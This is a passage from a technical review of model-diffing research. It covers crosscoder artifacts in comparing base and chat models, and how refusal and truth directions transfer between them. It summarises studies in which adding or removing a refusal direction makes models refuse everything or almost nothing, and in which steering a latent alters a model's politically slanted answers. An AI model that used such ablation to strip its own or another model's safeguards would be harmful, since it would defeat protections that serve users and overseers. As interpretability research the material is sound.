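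The penalty helps to separate the groups cleanly because it adds the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 1. Lengthening its base vector from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead joined the two vectors into one and used its length, √(1² + 0.1²), the same change would raise it by only about 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes small base vectors all the way to zero, which is useful for finding exclusive latents but can also create false ones.

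### Two ways a shared concept can look chat-only

Minder and colleagues identified two artifacts of the L1 penalty. In the first, complete shrinkage, the base model represents a concept more weakly than the chat model does, and the penalty shrinks the base vector to zero.

Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models and is active on the same tokens, at strength 10 in the chat model and 3 in the base model. Let one latent contribute an amount a to the chat reconstruction and b to the base reconstruction, and set λ to 8. The loss on each of these tokens is

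(10 − a)² + (3 − b)² + 8(a + b)

which is lowest at a = 6 and b = 0. Raising b from 0 to 1 would reduce the base model's squared error from 9 to 4, but it would add 8 to the penalty. The best base vector therefore has length zero, r is 1, and the latent counts as chat-only. The base model's share of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error.

The second artifact is latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Suppose the concept is active at strength 10 on 80 tokens in each model, and 60 of those tokens are the same. The most informative description uses three latents with the same direction: a shared one for the 60 common tokens, a chat-only one for the 20 tokens where only the chat model represents the concept, and a base-only one for the base model's other 20. If all the vectors have length 1, the penalty before multiplying by λ is

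60 × 10 × 2 + 20 × 10 + 20 × 10 = 1,600

But the crosscoder can reconstruct both models just as well with two latents, a chat-only one active on all 80 of the chat model's tokens and a base-only one active on all 80 of the base model's. The penalty is then 80 × 10 + 80 × 10, which is again 1,600. Both solutions have the same training loss, but the second uses fewer latents, which helps when the dictionary is too small for everything in the activations. The chat-only latent in the second solution has an r of 1, even though the base model represents the same concept in the same direction on three quarters of the tokens where the latent is active.

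Decoupling also happens in practice. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some of these pairs, the two latents were often active together.

### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a latent's contribution to the chat model is also present in the base model. For each latent, they find the number β_base that minimizes

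Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

over many tokens x_i. This is a least-squares problem with the solution

β_base = Σ_i f_j(x_i) (d_j,chat · h_base(x_i)) / (‖d_j,chat‖² Σ_i f_j(x_i)²)

They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model has nothing along this direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. The ratio is more reliable than β_base alone, which can be above zero just because the latent's direction overlaps with other features.

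The same calculation can show which artifact is responsible. Minder and colleagues repeat it on the two models' reconstruction errors, computed with the latent's own contribution left out of the reconstructions, and then on the reconstructions themselves. Shrinkage raises the error ratio, and decoupling raises the reconstruction ratio. In the examples above, the shrunken latent has an error ratio of 3/10, or 0.3, and the decoupled one has a reconstruction ratio of 60/80, or 0.75. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both latents fail.

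Latent scaling can miss a concept whose direction rotates between the two models, because it tests for the concept in the base model along the chat model's direction. If the concept is equally strong in both models but its directions differ by an angle θ, ν is roughly cos θ. A 10-degree rotation barely changes ν, but an 80-degree rotation lowers it to 0.17, and the concept looks absent from the base model. The crosscoder would normally represent such a concept as a shared latent with two different directions, so latent scaling would not need to check it. But if shrinkage or decoupling has already made the concept's latent chat-only, latent scaling won't detect the mistake.

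Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values of f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) and sets the other strengths to zero, so that an average of k latents are active per token. The loss no longer favors shrinking a base vector that improves the reconstruction. Decoupling also uses more of the limited activations. In the example above, the two-latent solution uses 160 activations in total and the three-latent solution uses 100, so the two-latent solution leaves fewer for other features.

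BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. They found more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents did not rise.

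### How many latents are chat-only

Both crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They use activations from layer 13 of 26, collected on a mixture of web text and conversations.

| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |

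Most of the remaining latents fall between the three groups. About two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents have a ratio above 0.6, so what they represent is also substantially present in the base model. Only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents has a ratio that high. The BatchTopK crosscoder also has 301 strongly chat-specific latents, with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK latents count as chat-only by relative norm, so that measure misses some latents that latent scaling would accept.

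The pattern is similar for Llama 3.1 8B. The L1 crosscoder finds 2,442 chat-only latents, of which 1,210 have a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder finds 97, of which 13 have a ratio above 0.6. For a version of Gemma's chat model trained further on medical text, the L1 crosscoder finds 246 latents exclusive to the medical model, and 235 of them fail. The BatchTopK crosscoder finds no exclusive latents.

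The number of chat-only latents isn't a reliable measure of how many concepts post-training added, because for the same two Gemma models it falls from 3,176 to 134 when only the sparsity method changes. The two models share 73 percent of latents with L1 and 85 percent with BatchTopK, which is good evidence that they respond to mostly the same properties of text.

Many of the 134 latents have a clear meaning. Some are active when the user states something false, asks the model about its own feelings or requests a summary, and others are active for different kinds of harmful request. Minder and colleagues tested two of the harmful-request latents by adding their directions to the chat model's activations while it read a question about making cheese. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model first declined, citing safety precautions, and with the one for stereotypes, it warned about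 harmful generalizations. In both cases it went on to discuss cheese-making. This shows that the directions affect the output, although the test used only one prompt.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

The crosscoder's latents might be easy to interpret but account for little of what makes the chat model behave differently. Minder and colleagues tested this by patching the base model's activation at layer 13. They replaced part of it with what the crosscoder attributes to the chat model and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the unmodified chat model's, using 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses.

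Patching in all the latents gives

ĥ_chat + (h_base − ĥ_base)

which is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation plus the part of the base activation that it failed to reconstruct. Compared with using the base activation unchanged, this reduced the KL divergence by 59 percent over whole responses and by 78 percent over the first nine tokens measured. (These are tokens two to ten, since Minder and colleagues left out the very first.) The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder's problem is that it labels its latents wrongly, rather than that it misses more of the difference.

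The early tokens matter because the two models differ most there. The KL divergence over the first nine tokens is more than three times the average over the whole response.

Minder and colleagues then did the reverse, combining the base reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. Over whole responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than patching in all the latents did. Over the first nine tokens, the reduction was less than half of what patching in all the latents achieved. The two reductions for whole responses add up to more than 100 percent, so they are not separate shares of the difference between the models. Still, much of what distinguishes the chat model in longer text is missing from the dictionary.

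The BatchTopK crosscoder leaves about 12 percent of the variance unexplained. As with a base model's SAE, even a good reconstruction can miss much of the difference between two similar activations. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct each model's activations, and it captures the difference between them only as a by-product.

Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm and patched in one half at a time. The half with the higher relative norms reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50 percent, and the other half reduced it by 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm did not identify the latents that most reduced the divergence, but latent scaling did. The half that ranked highest by latent scaling came close to the BatchTopK result.

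About 40 percent of the 134 chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where a user's message or the model's response begins and ends. To test how much this matters, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's real activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This left a KL divergence of 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, matching or slightly improving on the result of patching in the most chat-specific half of the latents on every token. The chat model's later layers can attend to these markers, so information stored there can influence the whole response.

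Researchers who leave template tokens out of a comparison will miss much of what post-training changed. Minder and colleagues labelled 4.3 percent of the latents in their L1 crosscoder chat-only. Another group trained a crosscoder on the same two models and layer, but without Gemma's chat template, and labelled 1.6 percent of its latents chat-only (265 of 16,384). Minder and colleagues suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons for the difference.

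But the models are also hard to compare on template tokens. A base model has usually seen few or no such tokens in pretraining, so its activations there may not represent anything definite, and part of the difference between the models could come from this unfamiliarity. In the Llama models, some template tokens have very different embeddings, and Minder and colleagues replaced several of them with ordinary tokens before training their crosscoders.

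### Fixing the exclusive latents in advance

Exclusive latents are often hard to interpret because they compete with shared ones for places in the dictionary. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a Claude-like model with its base. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers reproduced the higher frequency using artificial activations with known features when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450.

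The proposed explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in both models and incurs twice the penalty, so sharing doubles the net benefit of any feature worth representing. When the dictionary has too few latents for every feature, a latent exclusive to one model has to combine several features to be worth including.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced this competition by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and giving them only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. These latents captured much of what the models have in common, and most of the exclusive latents then had a single recognisable meaning. However, the method requires each designated latent to have the same direction in both models, so these latents can't be used as evidence for a shared basis.

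In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B and shared latents. Model A's exclusive latents read and help reconstruct only model A's activations, and their vectors for model B are exactly zero. Model B's exclusive latents work the same way.

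One comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, chat models from different developers, used 131,072 latents and reserved 5 percent of them, about 6,550, for each model. One of the Qwen latents represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen's answers about China more like propaganda, while weakening it made the model more willing to answer truthfully about Tiananmen Square. A standard crosscoder found only one version of this latent, which was less exclusive to Qwen, and found none of the narrower latents for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong.

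The dedicated crosscoder's design fixes the number of exclusive latents but not what they represent. If researchers trained it on two identical copies of one model, each copy would still have about 6,550 reserved latents, even though there would be no differences to find. Training would probably fill them with ordinary features, since using a latent for any feature that improves the reconstruction is better than leaving it unused. An additional loss term also encourages inactive latents to become useful. Running this comparison would show what the reserved latents contain when the models don't differ.

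Jiralerspong and Bricken's own results fit this view. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the dedicated crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard one, but it generally also gave more false positives, including shared concepts in places reserved for exclusive ones. They report that most exclusive latents in real models don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method for an initial search and confirming each finding with separate tests. Across five training runs with different random starts or partition sizes, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama four times, and the narrower Chinese latents two or three times.

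To test individual latents, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to convert each latent's direction. A language model then judged whether the original and converted directions changed their respective models' outputs in the same way. Latents from the reserved places failed to transfer more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder did. This is useful evidence because the map is independent of the crosscoder. But a map trained to minimize average error may convert rare features badly, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature.

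This method is harder to apply to a base model and its chat-tuned version than to two unrelated chat models. In preliminary experiments on base and chat pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are similar latents that each appear to be exclusive to one model. Because the two models have few real differences, the latents reserved for exclusive features are likely to duplicate shared ones.

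Reserved latents seem to work better when the fine-tuning is narrow and leaves a strong trace. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves capacity for non-shared features and passes the activation difference through it. The paper tests this method on 10 models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, and counts a success when a latent's top texts and its effect on the output both match that peculiarity. The method succeeded on all 10 models, compared with 6 for designated shared latents and 5 or 4 for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, depending on how many latents were active. However, because it subtracts activations, it relies on the two models sharing a basis, which an ordinary crosscoder does not require.

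### A new feature or an old one in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that post-training created from an existing one that has become active in new contexts (feature drift), because each latent has the same activation strength in both models. If a feature is active on a token in the chat model but not in the base model, a single shared latent can't represent this, even if the feature's direction is the same in both.

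In the decoupling example, even the most informative solution contains a chat-only latent for the 20 tokens on which only the chat model represents the concept. Its base vector is zero, and latent scaling gives a ratio of 0 because it uses only tokens where the latent is active. The latent passes every test for being chat-specific, even though the base model uses the same direction for the same concept on 80 other tokens.

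Comparing the directions of latents can reveal some of these cases. About 60 percent of the 109 matching pairs in the L1 crosscoder were active mainly in different contexts. Minder and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two models represent some concepts the same way but use them in different places. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no chat-only latent whose direction had a cosine above 0.9 with that of any latent with a relative norm below 0.6. The 134 chat-only latents are therefore probably not exact copies of any base-model features in the dictionary.

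This doesn't make them new, though. The search would miss a feature that had both drifted and rotated by 30 degrees, because its cosine would be 0.87. The search also leaves out latents with a relative norm between 0.6 and 0.9, where partly drifted features may well end up. If a single latent covered all 80 of the chat model's tokens in the example, the best base vector would be three quarters as long as the chat vector, giving a relative norm of 0.625.

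Drift may also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, many of them active in similar contexts. If post-training mainly added features, the chat model should have more exclusive latents. In another experiment, with artificial data, they gave both models the same features and varied only how often each feature was active in both models at once. The crosscoder wrongly labelled the features that were rarely active in both as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model.

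## The refusal direction in base models

Refusal is a useful test of whether post-training creates features or makes existing ones active in new contexts. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so refusal and its internal representation seem likely to first appear in post-training. Researchers can also find the representation with a difference in means, without an SAE or a crosscoder.

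### How researchers compute and test the direction

Researchers take the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at one layer, usually at the last token before the answer begins:

r = mean of h on harmful requests − mean of h on harmless requests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) called this vector the refusal direction. They found that adding it to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and that removing it makes refusals rare.

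The refusal direction r can be computed in one model alone, but using it in another model requires the two to share a basis. To test whether base and chat models do, researchers compute r_chat in the chat model and add it to the base model's activations, giving h_base + α r_chat, where α sets the strength. If the two models had unrelated coordinates, r_chat would be almost perpendicular to the base model's own refusal direction, and adding it should have no specific effect on refusal.

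The test is much less sensitive to smaller rotations. If the chat model's direction is rotated by an angle θ from the base model's, adding it still moves the base model's activations along the base model's own refusal direction, by cos θ times the original amount. At 60 degrees this is half the original amount, and doubling α restores it. Successful transfer is therefore good evidence that the two models don't use unrelated coordinates, but it can't establish the near-perfect match that subtraction requires.

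### Base models that refuse

Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through each base model and its chat-tuned version, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues take this to mean that the representation already exists in the base model and that post-training repurposes it for refusal. However, a direction that represents harmful content and has no connection to refusing would give the same result.

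In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether base models refuse harmful requests. They compared Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B with their official chat versions, and LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B, an early chat model built on it. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models 90 percent. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing indiscriminately.

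These rates depend on the prompt's format. A base model needs a prompt that looks like a conversation. Qwen's base model worked with the chat model's template, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers added colons to the template and changed the answering speaker's label from "model" to "assistant". For this reason, Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact percentages.

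Kissane and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from 32 pairs of requests in each model and added it to the base model at one layer and every token. With a direction from either model, the base models refused more than 88 percent of harmful requests. The wording of the answers differed slightly between the two directions. Both also made the base models refuse harmless requests, which is stronger evidence because the base models almost never did so without an added direction. Removing the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models eliminated nearly all of their refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that post-training reinforces a mechanism these two base models already have.

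Comparison with a random vector of the same length would show how much of this effect comes from simply disturbing the activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in chat models, comparing vectors built from refusal-related SAE latents with vectors built from random latents. The random ones had a much weaker and less regular effect. Base models probably behave similarly, although the control didn't include them.

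LLaMA 1 7B is the exception. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long, moralizing explanations. Directions from both models could induce refusals, but the base model's direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model outputs a claim that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. Removing Vicuna's direction suppressed refusals in Vicuna, but removing the base model's direction did not. Removal also failed to suppress refusals in the base model. For this pair, post-training seems to have added new representations of refusal or changed the old ones.

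### Chatbot text in pretraining

The two pairs with the cleanest transfer, Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2, are also the two whose base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text. Both came out well after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when its answers, including refusals, had already spread across the web. Some developers also add such text on purpose. Qwen's developers report that they pretrained Qwen2, the generation after Qwen1.5, partly on text generated by Qwen models and partly on instruction data, which they had also used for earlier Qwen models.

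Filtering pretraining data could have a similar effect, even if the data contained no chatbot text. Gemma 2's developers removed unsafe material from its pretraining data. If a corpus has few documents where someone answers a harmful request, a refusal becomes a more likely continuation of such a request. In either case, these base models don't reliably show what a model is like before any training as an assistant.

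The main reply to this objection is LLaMA 1 7B, which refused about half of the harmful requests even though its developers collected all of its web data before November 2022. One of the researchers later tested Pythia 12B, a larger model from the same family as those McCann compared. Its training corpus, the Pile, also predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13 percent of the requests when given a plain prompt with no system prompt (an introductory text that describes the assistant). With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, it refused all of them, though many of these were incompetent refusals. This kind of refusal may come from ordinary web text, where people often say that they can't help or don't know how.

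LLaMA 1 and Pythia strongly support the claim that base models can learn to refuse without reading chatbot transcripts, but they are poor evidence that such models share a refusal direction with their chat versions. The direction didn't transfer cleanly between the LLaMA 1 models, which had the worst transfer of any pair, and the Pythia check measured only refusal rates. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 is a less capable model, which could explain its odd refusals just as well as the lack of chatbot transcripts in its training data.

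*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows OLMo, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, through post-training. The base checkpoint rarely refused the 60 harmful prompts tested, while the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and all later ones refused nearly every prompt. The paper finds a working refusal direction from supervised fine-tuning onwards but not in the base checkpoint. However, it counts a direction as working if removing it reduces refusals, and refusals can't fall far in a model that rarely refuses. Adding the later direction to the base checkpoint would better test whether the base model can already use it.

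A researcher can subtract activations regardless of how the base model acquired its refusal direction, as long as both models share it, but the origin affects how to interpret the result. If the pretraining data already included chatbot refusals, the difference between the two models will understate what chat training teaches about refusal, because the base model had already learned some of it.

### From the base model to the chat model

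In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse transfer on the same Qwen and Gemma pairs and on Llama 3.1 8B. They added refusal directions to chat models and counted refusals on 100 harmless requests. Their fourth model is Tülu 3 SFT, which a different developer made from the same Llama base model using only supervised fine-tuning.

| Chat model | Nothing added | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
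|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Tülu 3 SFT (8B) | 1% | 100% | 85% |

The base direction is far less effective than the chat model's own direction in every case except Tülu. In the Llama family, the base direction also has very low cosine similarity with the directions of both chat models. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. This seems to contradict Kissane and colleagues, who had studied two of the same pairs, but most of their experiments added directions to the base model, whereas Du and colleagues add them to the chat model.

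As with SAE transfer, a rotation alone would not produce this asymmetry. A change in feature strengths could. Let D again hold the feature directions, and suppose both models share it. Leaving out the dictionary's errors, the two refusal directions are

r_base = D Δ_base and r_chat = D Δ_chat

where Δ lists how much stronger each feature is, on average, on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The refusal direction is thus a weighted sum of many features, and it changes whenever the weights do.

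For example, both models might have the same two perpendicular features, one that leads to refusal and one for the subject of the request, such as weapons. If Δ is (1, 3) in the base model and (6, 2) in the chat model, the two refusal directions have a cosine of 12/20, or 0.6, and are about 53 degrees apart, even though the features themselves have the same directions in both models. Adding the chat direction to the base model strengthens the refusal feature by 6, which may well be enough to trigger a refusal. Adding the base direction to the chat model strengthens it by only 1. Multiplying the base direction by 6 would raise that to 6, but it would also strengthen the weapons feature by 18, which could spoil the answer before any refusal appears.

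The failure may therefore come partly from the base vector being too weak or containing too much besides refusal. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, while Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength. Removal experiments help test whether length is the problem, because their effect doesn't depend on it. In Qwen, removing the base direction from the chat model had most of the effect of removing the chat model's own direction. In Gemma it had little effect, so the vector's length can't fully explain the failure there.

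The cosine for Llama may also be low because the two directions come from different token positions. Du and colleagues selected the most effective layer and token position separately for each model, which gave the fourth token from the end of the prompt for the Llama base model and the last token for the Instruct model. A transformer can represent quite different things at those two positions, even within one model. The Qwen and Gemma directions come from the same layer and position in both the base and chat models, so those comparisons are more reliable.

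The Tülu results are the best evidence of shared coordinates in these experiments. Tülu's refusal direction made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse 98 percent of harmless requests, almost as many as the Instruct model's own direction did. Two developers post-trained these models separately from the same base model. If each post-training had rotated the space in its own way, Tülu's direction should not have worked in the Instruct model. Both models most likely kept the base model's coordinates, even though the refusal direction measured in the base model transfers badly to one of them. The two developers might have caused similar changes by training on similar refusals, so the argument isn't conclusive.

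Du and colleagues suggest that the Instruct model's preference optimization made it less ready to refuse, which would explain why the base direction works on Tülu and not on Instruct. But the two models also differ in developer and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one stage of training.

### Which base-model features the chat direction uses

Galichin and colleagues analyzed the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B using the base model's SAE at layer 15. For each latent, they computed how much more active it was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. They then took each model's 64 latents with the largest differences and searched for the non-negative combination of their directions closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

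The latents selected from the chat model rebuilt the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51, and those selected from the base model with 0.34. Only 5 of the 64 latents were the same in both sets. When the researchers added the direction rebuilt from the chat model's latents to the chat model, it refused harmless requests about half the time. With the direction rebuilt from the base model's latents, it refused them less than 5 percent of the time. The researchers interpret this as feature drift.

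This account is incomplete, because at a cosine of 0.51 the 64 latents capture only 26 percent of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest might consist of many weaker latents, or of directions that the base SAE lacks. Even the lower cosine is above chance, since Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and the best combination of 64 random directions would reach only about 0.17 on average. The features that harmful requests activate in the base model are therefore related to the chat model's refusal direction, though not closely enough to trigger refusals.

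Other work suggests that the small number of latents is the main limit. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also studied Gemma 2 2B and measured how well whole SAEs reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. The public base-model SAE reached a cosine similarity of 0.86. A "chat SAE", made by training the base SAE further on conversations, reached 0.98. The base SAE therefore captures most of the refusal direction but misses 26 percent of its squared length, compared with 4 percent for the chat SAE.

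Post-training may not have created that quarter. The further training changed the text the SAE had seen, and Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on base models could approximate refusal directions if their training data focused on chat. This agrees with the reconstruction experiments, where unfamiliar text worsened a transferred SAE's reconstructions more than the change of model did.

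### Whether the two refusal studies conflict

Galichin et al. and Kissane et al. mostly answer different questions. Adding the chat direction to a base model tests whether the model's later layers can turn it into a refusal. Comparing active latents tests whether harmful requests activate that direction in the base model on their own. A base model could easily refuse when the direction is added even if harmful requests don't activate it, and feature drift would then be a good description of what post-training did.

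Some disagreement remains about whether base models refuse on their own. Kissane and colleagues found that they do, and that in Gemma 2 9B these refusals depend on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues also found that base-model activations align with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful instructions. Galichin and colleagues, however, describe refusal as absent from base models.

The prompts are a likely reason. Galichin and colleagues gave the base model only the instruction and a line break, and recorded the activation on the line break. That prompt doesn't indicate that an assistant is about to answer, so a base model could just as well continue with a second instruction. Kissane and colleagues labelled the speakers. For the chat model, Galichin and colleagues used the last token of the chat template. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are most active on the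 template's closing tokens and much weaker when those tokens are missing. Part of the low overlap between the two sets of 64 latents could therefore come from the difference in prompts. The models also differ in size, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Repeating the latent comparison with a labelled conversation in both models would resolve much of this question.

A base model may have only part of the chat model's refusal direction. In chat models, Yeo and colleagues found one set of features for harmful content and another, later in the computation, for refusing. Suppressing the harm features in Gemma weakened the refusal features by about half, while suppressing random features barely affected them. A direction computed as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests includes both sets. A base model may represent harm much as the chat model does but link it to refusal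 only weakly, in which case the base and chat directions would partly match.

### Several refusal directions

Joad and colleagues tested whether a model has only one refusal direction, as the name "the refusal direction" implies. In chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, they computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests for help with crimes, of questions too incomplete to answer and of tasks the model has no means of doing. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

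Still, adding nearly any of these directions increased refusals on both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, the one for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, while those from safety datasets produced warnings about harm. The similarity in refusal rates is partly due to using strengths at which the models refuse almost everything, which leaves little room for differences. There were exceptions, such as in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate on harmful requests unchanged at 50 percent.

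Joad and colleagues use SAE latents to explain the similar effects. A small core of latents is active across all 11 kinds of refusal, while a larger set is active in only one or a few. They tested only chat models and make no claim about base models.

This weakens the evidence from a successful transfer. If directions with cosines of 0.5 all cause refusals in the same chat model, then a chat direction can cause refusals in a base model without matching the base model's own direction, as long as it includes enough of whatever the base model's later layers turn into a refusal. The style of the resulting refusals is more informative than their number. For instance, LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals resemble what Joad and colleagues obtained from the direction for incomplete requests. Perhaps the LLaMA base model's difference in means picked up a different kind of refusal from Vicuna's, rather than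 a rotated version of the same one.

The refusal direction also depends on how a developer trains the model to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) post-trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B) with each of three methods: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The reasoning method produced the most distinct direction.

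Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method as well as the data. This is reasonable for the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, which used the same prompts. But ORPO had a different training set, because it requires a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. Whatever the cause, a base model has no single chat counterpart for its refusal direction to match, and a result for one chat version may not hold for another made from the same base.

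The two models may share a core set of features that lead to refusal, which each model combines with different other features. This is easier to defend than the claim that they share a single direction. A shared core would be enough for subtraction to work, but showing that it exists would require comparing the core latents one by one in the base and chat models. Until someone does this, the cosine between a base and a chat refusal direction should be compared with a reference value. A cosine of 0.5 is no lower than what Joad and colleagues found between two kinds of refusal inside a single model, so it does not by itself show that the direction rotated between the base and chat models.

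## Truth, persona, evaluation-awareness and reasoning directions in base models

Developers deliberately train refusal into chat models, but many directions represent properties that a model could learn from pretraining alone, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers often say that such a direction is "already in the base model", which can mean three things, each requiring its own test.

A direction passes the decoding test if a researcher can compute it from the base model's activations and use it to distinguish new texts that have the property from those that don't. It passes the effect test if adding it to the base model's activations, or removing it, changes that model's output in the expected way. It passes the transfer test if the same vector works in both the base model and the chat model without conversion.

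Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. A base model may represent a property that doesn't affect its answers, in which case probes succeed but steering does nothing. Steering can also work along a direction that detects the property poorly, if the behaviour has other causes. Only the transfer test directly tests whether the two models share a basis, and a direction can pass it despite a moderate rotation between the models, as the refusal direction did.

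### Truth

Du and colleagues looked for a truthfulness direction in Llama 3.1 8B, its Instruct version and Tülu 3 SFT. They took layer 12 activations at the last token of short statements such as "The otter is a mammal", then subtracted the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones. The base model's truthfulness direction has high cosine similarity with those of the two chat models, but its refusal direction does not have high similarity with theirs.

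To use the vector as a probe, they took its dot product with an activation and converted the result into a probability that the statement is true. They always computed the vector on five subjects and tested it on a sixth, so a vector that had only captured something specific to place names, for example, would fail.

For the effect and transfer tests, the model read four labelled examples and then had to answer TRUE or FALSE for a new statement. Du and colleagues added the vector to make false statements look true, or subtracted it to do the reverse. If P is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over false statements, and P′ is the same quantity after adding the vector, the effect is

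(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model became certain of the wrong answer. The results below are for the Instruct model.

| Subject of the statements | Accuracy, Instruct probe | Accuracy, base probe | Effect, Instruct vector | Effect, base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
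| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's vector works as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own vector. It also works in the base model, with accuracies of 77 to 97 percent and effects of 0.61 to 0.83, so truth passes all three tests. Tülu and the base and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B give similar results. Most effects are well below 1, which leaves room for a worse vector to show a smaller effect. Still, the base vector could point in a moderately different direction and make up for it by being longer. The experiments also only move vectors from the base model to the chat models.

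The base probe is more accurate on cities in the Instruct model (96 percent) than in the base model (81 percent). Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along the same direction. A shift in the average activation could also have raised accuracy if it moved the two groups to the correct sides of the probe's threshold.

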